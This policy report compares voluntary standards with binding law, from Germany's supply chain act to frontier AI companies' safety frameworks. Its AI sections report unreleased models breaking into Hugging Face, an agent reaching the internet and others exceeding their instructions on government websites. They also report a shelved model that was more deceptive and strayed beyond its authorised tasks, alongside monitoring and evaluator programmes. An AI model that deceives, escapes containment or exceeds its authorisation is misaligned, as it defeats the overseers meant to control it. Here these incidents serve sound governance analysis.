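The EU narrowed the directive's scope before passing it. The Commission's 2022 proposal covered companies with more than 500 employees and a turnover above €150 million, and the 2024 text raised both thresholds. In 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Omnibus, to cut the directive back further. The European Parliament approved the changes in December 2025 and the member states' governments approved them on 24 February 2026, according to Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal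 of the European Union*. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, sets out the new thresholds and deadlines.

| EU due diligence directive | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Worldwide turnover | Over €450 million | Over €1.5 billion |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
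| Regular review of whether measures work | Every year | Every five years |
| EU-wide rule on liability to victims | Yes | No |

No company will have to comply with the EU rules until five years after the directive came into force.

Germany began to loosen its own act at the same time. A government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), would abolish the yearly report retroactively to January 2023. The due diligence duties would stay, but BAFA could fine companies only for failing to prevent or remedy harm to people, or for failing to set up a complaints procedure. It could no longer fine a company for skipping the risk analysis, even though most companies had fallen short at that step in 2020.

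The government estimated that dropping the report would save businesses about €4.1 million a year, or about €800 for each of the roughly 5,200 companies that had to report. Due diligence costs far more than the report, so the bill removes a cheap source of public information but leaves most of the cost in place.

The economics ministry reduced enforcement without waiting for parliament. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and that the online reporting form has been out of use since November. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, published in August 2026, found that 83 of the 101 posts in BAFA's supply chain department were filled and that only 38 of those staff were working on supply chain checks. In an internal letter, the ministry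 welcomed the use of the department's staff elsewhere. Parliament had debated the bill in January but had still not voted on it. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the act kept its legal obligation, but BAFA lost much of its capacity to apply it.

In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed to adopt the weakened EU rules unchanged, with legislation planned for the autumn. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, estimates that 150 companies would remain covered, about 3% of those that had to report under the 2021 act. Grabosch (2026), in *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a legal opinion for campaigners, argues that European and international law limit how far Germany may weaken its existing act, and that parts of the Omnibus may be unlawful.

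Business groups, official bodies and politicians supported the cuts. The Vereinigung der Bayerischen Wirtschaft, a Bavarian business association, asks for the act's complete abolition in its lobby register entry *Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz* (2025). VKU (2026), an association of municipal utilities, asked members of the Bundestag for the narrower EU scope. The council that reviews the cost of new laws and the chamber that represents Germany's states also asked for the narrower scope. In Brussels, Germany's Christian Democrats pushed for the weaker directive, and their European group passed it with votes from parties to its right, including the far right. In 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had called for the EU to scrap the directive, and the head of the oil company ExxonMobil had campaigned against it.

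Business was divided, and scores of companies and business groups had asked the EU to keep the core duties. More than one party was responsible for the retreat. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes*, traces its start to the previous government, when a Green minister ran the economics ministry.

This retreat is not a case of soft law displacing binding law. The main arguments in the German documents are cost and the disadvantage to German firms if their rivals elsewhere in Europe face lighter rules. Once the EU directive was weaker than the German act, opponents could present the cuts as simple alignment with Europe. The directive, a binding standard, thus gave governments a respectable reason to ask for less, which critics usually accuse voluntary standards of doing.

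### When a voluntary scheme keeps a law away

Economic theory predicts that self-regulation will pre-empt binding law under some conditions. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, activists and a regulator responding to one another over time. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts when no regulator is active, and activists gain. If a regulator is active, companies do so to keep public regulation away. On this model, the same code could be progress in a country with a weak government but hinder law in one that was about to legislate.

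Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, tested whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for government regulation, which could delay binding law. In experiments, they gave information about voluntary environmental programmes to three groups that often press for environmental rules (voters, environmental activists and government officials) and measured how much regulation each group then wanted. The study of public attitudes covered six environmental issues. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined.

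The result for activists and officials is the most troubling, because one would expect people who know the subject to be harder to satisfy with a modest programme. But the experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and party leaders, and campaigners would normally explain what the programme left out. A small drop in support could defeat a bill with a narrow majority but make no difference to one with a large majority.

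The condition about membership fits the German case. With 13–17% of companies compliant, nobody could plausibly claim that industry had solved the problem.

An American bill to create a federal commission on video game ratings went no further after the industry set up its own scheme, which nearly every company joined. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games in 1993 and introduced the bill in early 1994. The industry presented its own ratings board to Congress that summer and began rating games in September. Large retailers would not stock unrated games, so the scheme soon covered almost the whole console market.

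The industry's voluntary rating code protected it again years later. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the industry sued. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on free speech grounds in 2011, and the majority also reasoned that the voluntary ratings already did much to keep such games from minors and left only a modest gap. Undercover tests by the Federal Trade Commission had found that about one in five underage shoppers could still buy a game rated for adults, though game shops did better in these tests than sellers of films and music. The threat of an earlier bill had helped bring about the code, which then weakened the case for legislation.

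Governments have also used the UN Guiding Principles to argue against binding law. When the Human Rights Council voted in 2014 to begin talks on a binding treaty on business and human rights, American diplomats opposed the plan partly because they thought it would undermine work on the principles. The talks went ahead, but more than a decade later governments had still not agreed on a text. Ruggie's doubts about a treaty suggest they would have struggled anyway.

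### Whether the laws changed more than the principles had

Legal force has clearly produced some changes that the UN Guiding Principles could not. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the French postal company La Poste to redo the risk map in its vigilance plan, use that map as the basis for checking suppliers and subcontractors, and set up its alert system after consulting the unions. An appeal court upheld the order in 2025. A union had brought the case over the treatment of undocumented workers at subcontractors. Under the principles alone, the union could have published the same criticism but could not have forced La Poste to rewrite the plan. The order shows a change in policy but does not establish that subcontractors treated workers better.

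In 2023 lorry drivers for a Polish haulier stopped at a motorway service area at Gräfenhausen, near Frankfurt, and refused to move until they received their unpaid wages. BAFA, the agency that enforces Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, questioned German companies whose supply chains included the haulier, and the drivers eventually got money. The act had given those companies a new legal reason to care about a subcontractor's pay. But the drivers were also holding the cargo, and the press was covering the strike, so it might have succeeded without the act.

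Laws may also cause harm that voluntary standards do not. The iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), from the employer-funded German Economic Institute, warns that even the reduced EU directive could lead European companies to import less from developing countries. If a buyer leaves a risky country to avoid a fine, its supply chain looks cleaner, but workers there may lose their jobs. Both the UN Guiding Principles and the laws based on them discourage hasty exits, but a company facing penalties has more reason to leave.

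These cases cannot show how much the average company changed. The yearly reports to BAFA could have helped, since they would have covered thousands of companies using a common form. The 2020 survey would have provided a rough baseline for the largest of them. The German bill would remove the reporting duty from the act's first year onward, and with it much of the evidence on whether the act was working.

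### How to tell which effect is larger

Voluntary standards can make a law more likely but also delay it. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a voluntary standard a parliament has a 30% chance of passing a good law now, which gives an average of 6 years of protection over the next 20 (0.3 × 20). If a standard raises the chance to 50% but delays the law by four years, the average is 8 years (0.5 × 16). With that delay, the standard helps as long as it raises the chance above 37.5%. But if parliament guts the delayed law after five years, the average falls to 2.5 years, and the standard has done harm unless it improved conduct in the meantime.

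Researchers cannot estimate these chances by checking whether industries with codes end up with more laws. Industries tend to write codes when a law already looks likely, so codes and laws would appear together even if every code reduced the chance of legislation. A better test would compare many countries under one international code, where the share of companies that joined differed for reasons unrelated to local politics. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, parliaments should drop bills mainly where nearly every company joined. Where few joined, the code should make little difference or even help the bill's supporters, as the survey did in Germany.

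The effect of binding law on practice is easier to test, and Germany is a good place to do it. The 2020 survey covered companies with more than 500 employees, but the act binds only those with at least 1,000, so researchers could repeat the survey and compare how much companies above and below that threshold had improved. Large companies often pass their duties on to smaller suppliers through contracts, which would make the act's effect look smaller than it was. Random visits to suppliers would be better than questionnaires, but no one made such visits before the act, so there is no baseline.

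If Germany adopts the EU thresholds, thousands of companies will lose their legal duty at once, which would provide a second test. If, for example, 60% of them had a proper procedure for finding harm while the act was in force, and 55% still had one three years after leaving its scope, the law would have created habits that no longer depended on it, much as Ruggie hoped. If the share fell back to the 20–24% of 2020, the procedures had depended on the penalties. Companies may have started to relax their procedures when the ministry scaled back enforcement in 2025, so researchers would need to measure them before the new thresholds take effect.

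## What frontier AI companies have done under their own safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies write their own standards, whereas the German government measured companies against one that came out of a UN process. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that rely on the AI companies' standards. The companies have broken some of their promises and loosened others. OpenAI held back valuable work on safety grounds several times in 2026, though mostly after something had already gone wrong.

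### How a framework works

Under a frontier AI safety framework, a company names the dangers it worries about, decides how capable a model would have to be to pose each one, tests its models for those capabilities, and promises certain safeguards if a model has them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Nine of the twelve monitor only two to four areas of danger, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Most companies do not explain why they left a danger out, and none describes a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet.

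The company then sets capability thresholds for each danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Other thresholds are vaguer. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many rely on unmeasurable words such as "severe".

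Companies then test the new model, for example by giving it a copy of a corporate network and seeing whether it can break in. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or the model may have hidden what it can do. Stelling and colleagues want companies to leave a safety margin below each threshold, since dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

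A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Some protect it from theft, and others, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limit what users can do with it. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should commit the company to stop if it cannot get the safeguards working.

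Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which top management can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees management's decisions.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Two months later Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and asked companies to set out their safety policies. OpenAI said in its summit statement that it was preparing a framework, which it published that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and a few more joined them later.

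Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that published a framework and six that signed the promise but did not publish one, among them France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Elon Musk's xAI finished its framework only in August 2025, six months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. Neither seems to have faced any penalty for this. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported on the company's own progress before the Paris meeting, but the summits had set up no body to check such reports.

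The Seoul promise can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. Some of the other nine companies might have followed them anyway, but a company such as Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, seems unlikely to have done so by early 2025 without a summit in Seoul.

### Grades for documents and evidence about conduct

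AI companies' oldest promises to a government date from July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

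The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four of 30), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

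A company that scored zero may still have acted, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them.

Wang and colleagues found good evidence of how little some signatories disclosed, but weak evidence that signing made any of them act differently. They scored no companies that had refused to sign. Their automated search also covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did before it signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest, but they are also the largest developers and have the most staff to write reports.

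In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks themselves against 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

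These marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best clauses would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Hiring an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so the novelty of AI is a poor excuse for these gaps.

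SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and G42 ranked third in the assessment. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can recheck them, which they cannot do with the Access to Medicine Index.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses more than the companies' framework documents. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. The final grades are averages of the panellists' judgements. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek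 failed.

| Company | SaferAI score for the framework's text | Future of Life Institute grade for the framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C− |
| xAI | 16% | D | D− | F |

The two sets of grades rank these companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes firmer commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Grading a framework on how firm its commitments are is reasonable, but a company can get full marks for a commitment that it later breaks.

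xAI's record shows how much a grade for a document can miss. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and a promise to share test results. In July 2025 the company released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds. A month later xAI published its final framework, and the thresholds had gone. Stelling and colleagues recount all this, but their method scores only the final text, so xAI's 16% is the same as that of Nvidia, which has no such episode in their account.

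The clearest case of a company following its framework came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it turned on the stronger safeguards its policy required at that threshold. These included filters that block dangerous answers, which use computing power and sometimes block answers to harmless questions. No public accident had forced the decision, so the framework is the most likely reason for its timing, although Anthropic might eventually have added filters without it.

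### What the companies rewrote

About a week before that release, Anthropic revised its policy so that the stronger security standard no longer had to stop certain insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. The framework led Anthropic to add safeguards, but the company also loosened its requirements just before it had to meet them.

| Revision | What loosened | What tightened |
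|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; requirements may fall if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards | Clearer rule for safeguards during development |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause now depends partly on competitors | Regular published risk reports, with some outside review |
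| OpenAI, August 2026 | | Compulsory monitoring of more training and testing |

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because its other policies already covered it. Under the clause about rivals, it promised to check that the overall risk had changed before adjusting anything, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. No outsider is responsible for confirming any of this.

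Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Under version 3.0, it promises to hold back only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

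The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, which some reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Kaplan has a point that if only the most careful company stops, the next dangerous model will come from a less careful one. But a conditional promise does little to restrain companies if they all make it, because each can cite the others as a reason to continue. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. The condition also lets Anthropic judge its own position in the race, so it could decide that the condition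 does not apply.

They add that most companies do not publish a list of changes to their frameworks with reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a weakening of the company's commitments. Companies do need to revise their frameworks, because capability tests go out of date.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any framework built on thresholds has this weakness, because the strictest safeguards start only when the company believes that a model is dangerous. If the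 company underestimates the model, those safeguards don't start.

OpenAI immediately stopped model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later explained its next steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited both the break-in and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

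OpenAI's new monitoring system uses automated detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which is less than 20% of its total computing cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

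On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which OpenAI's controls should have prevented. The company stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

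During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost perhaps a month of sales and the work it had put into the shelved version.

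| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What happened first | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped some research runs, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Probably not, as no model had a Critical rating |
| Added monitoring for all tool use by Astra, 7 August | OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical | Yes, a Critical model needs safeguards during development |
| Paused some training for two weeks, by August | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra | Partly |
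| Paused training and testing, September | An agent reached the internet | Not clearly |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Not clearly |

The framework's influence is clearest in the case of Astra. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical and extended its monitoring. It kept many Astra runs paused until they met a stricter security standard, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. The rule predated the model, and OpenAI followed it even though that meant holding up its own work. However, most of the stricter security measures came out of the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have interpreted "safeguards" less strictly.

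The September pause owes more to the incident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI explained that its safety case had failed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. This one had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Yet OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, still called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that the company was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI therefore paused because of a practice that it had not yet written into its rules, which is the reverse of decoupling.

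The incidents produced much of the outside pressure, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Lawmakers and experts were urging companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown themselves. The federal government was not going to force one. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI may have hoped that a visible pause would calm its critics. It may also have realised that it did not know how many more gaps there were.

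Anthropic also had a framework and faced the same public debate, but it said in August that it did not need to slow down, so a framework and public pressure together are not enough to produce a pause. The wording of a company's pledge was also a poor guide to whether it would pause. The Future of Life Institute's panel, using evidence up to 3 June, counted OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their promise to pause, but OpenAI paused twice in the next four months.

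### Who gets to look inside

After details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

On 29 September the White House published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In early December the companies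 decided to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to deal with control standards and board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

In October, Anthropic gave access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

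OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company had asked in September that assessors give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is normal for security flaws, since publishing one before it is fixed helps attackers, but it also lets the company control when bad news appears.

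Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of past training runs and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

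The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the September incident happened during training. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report and could act on the warning, but lawmakers and the public would not learn of the danger from Transluce.

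Apollo Research has a larger team and more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their own controls. They too may publicly describe the limits on their work.

Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standard for such assessments exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to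 deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. A company can therefore meet a weaker voluntary commitment while breaking an earlier one.

It is too early for the OpenAI assessments to have produced results, but there is already some evidence that outside evaluators can publish uncomfortable findings. A METR report in November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models alarmed several people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation.

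### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

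California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that also covers the risks of models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue.

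New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws hold a company to what it has written, which gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a compliance document separate from their main safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets the European and Californian rules, and said that its *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies to models that the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and Stelling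 and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, the more ambitious promises will remain voluntary, as they were in 2023.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was over the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no firm evidence of this. It conceded that the text was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied.

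Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and only a court or a regulator can settle that. There seem to have been no fines so far under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for frontier models.

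## What the earlier record predicts for AI safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies have had safety frameworks for only three years, and regulators have barely begun to enforce the laws that refer to them. Older voluntary schemes have decades of results, but how well those results predict the effects of AI frameworks depends on which industry AI resembles, and people who make such comparisons mostly disagree about that.

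### Which industry does AI resemble?

The most hopeful comparison is with aviation and nuclear power. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that industry consortia were key to making both safer, and they draw lessons for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the largest AI developers. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford writes that early airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and these later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. On this account, a voluntary trial gives lawmakers evidence that a rule will work.

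Both industries also had strong regulators for decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the consortia caused. Aviation did get legislation. In video games, a voluntary rating code helped prevent it, so using that industry as the precedent would lead to a different prediction for AI.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines why self-regulation held up among nuclear operators, who knew they shared a reputation. The operators' mutual insurer sells policies only to members of INPO, the industry's inspection body, so leaving INPO would be expensive. INPO once got an operator's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout also reports an argument that the scheme lasts only because the operators still fear stricter regulation.

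AI developers share a reputation too, and Trout expects a disaster at one of them to hurt the rest. But each has an incentive to cut corners and let its competitors bear most of the cost. Even if they all mean well, the more developers there are, the likelier it is that one wrongly decides its model is safe. Trout thinks the Forum has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO, and proposes compulsory insurance, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests a similar mutual. Another compares AI with the car and chemical industries and expects more pressure to cut corners in AI, because the winner may take the whole market.

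Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts that insurance can do so much. Private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government has to provide more. Thomas would rather copy FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business, and a broker cannot trade without joining. Thomas thinks compulsory membership matters most, because careful companies then don't have to compete with rivals outside the rules.

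Google has proposed a body of this kind, but its audits would be voluntary in the version Walker (2026) describes in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting that way but wants a precise plan for moving to binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). The Cato Institute objects that such a body would exercise public power without accountability if the government supervised it loosely, while close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

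FINRA membership is compulsory, so its record is weak evidence of what AI companies will do under frameworks they can rewrite. The drug industry's record also suggests that companies' behaviour depends on outside pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely skimp on safety tests, because regulators would reject the drug, injured patients would sue and doctors prefer proven medicines. The same companies have been slow to cut prices in poor countries, where the main pressure comes from campaigners and a ranking. AI companies face much weaker versions of all the checks on drug safety.

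### The features that mattered

| Scheme | Firms | Cost of keeping the rules | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who punishes it? | Is there a regulator behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | 130–160 in the main study | High for real cuts in emissions | They see emissions, not breaches of the codes | Nobody, in practice | Only for ordinary pollution law |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Every US operator | High | Other operators can | Insurer and fellow executives | Yes, and it can close a plant |
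| Bangladesh Accord | Over 200 clothing companies | High for factories | Yes, in published inspections | Buyers and arbitrators | No, but the contract is binding |
| Access to Medicine Index | 20 | Low for plans, high for prices | Partly | Nobody, beyond a lower rank | No |
| AI safety frameworks | About a dozen | Low for documents, high for delays | Rarely | Customers, staff and the press | Partly, in the EU and some US states |

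AI looks most like nuclear power in its number of firms, and a dozen companies can watch one another more easily than 150. But American nuclear operators faced little competition, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. AI is closer in that respect to the chemical industry, where self-regulation failed to cut pollution. The few AI companies are also powerful, and Thomas points out that each would have great political influence over any body that tried to discipline it.

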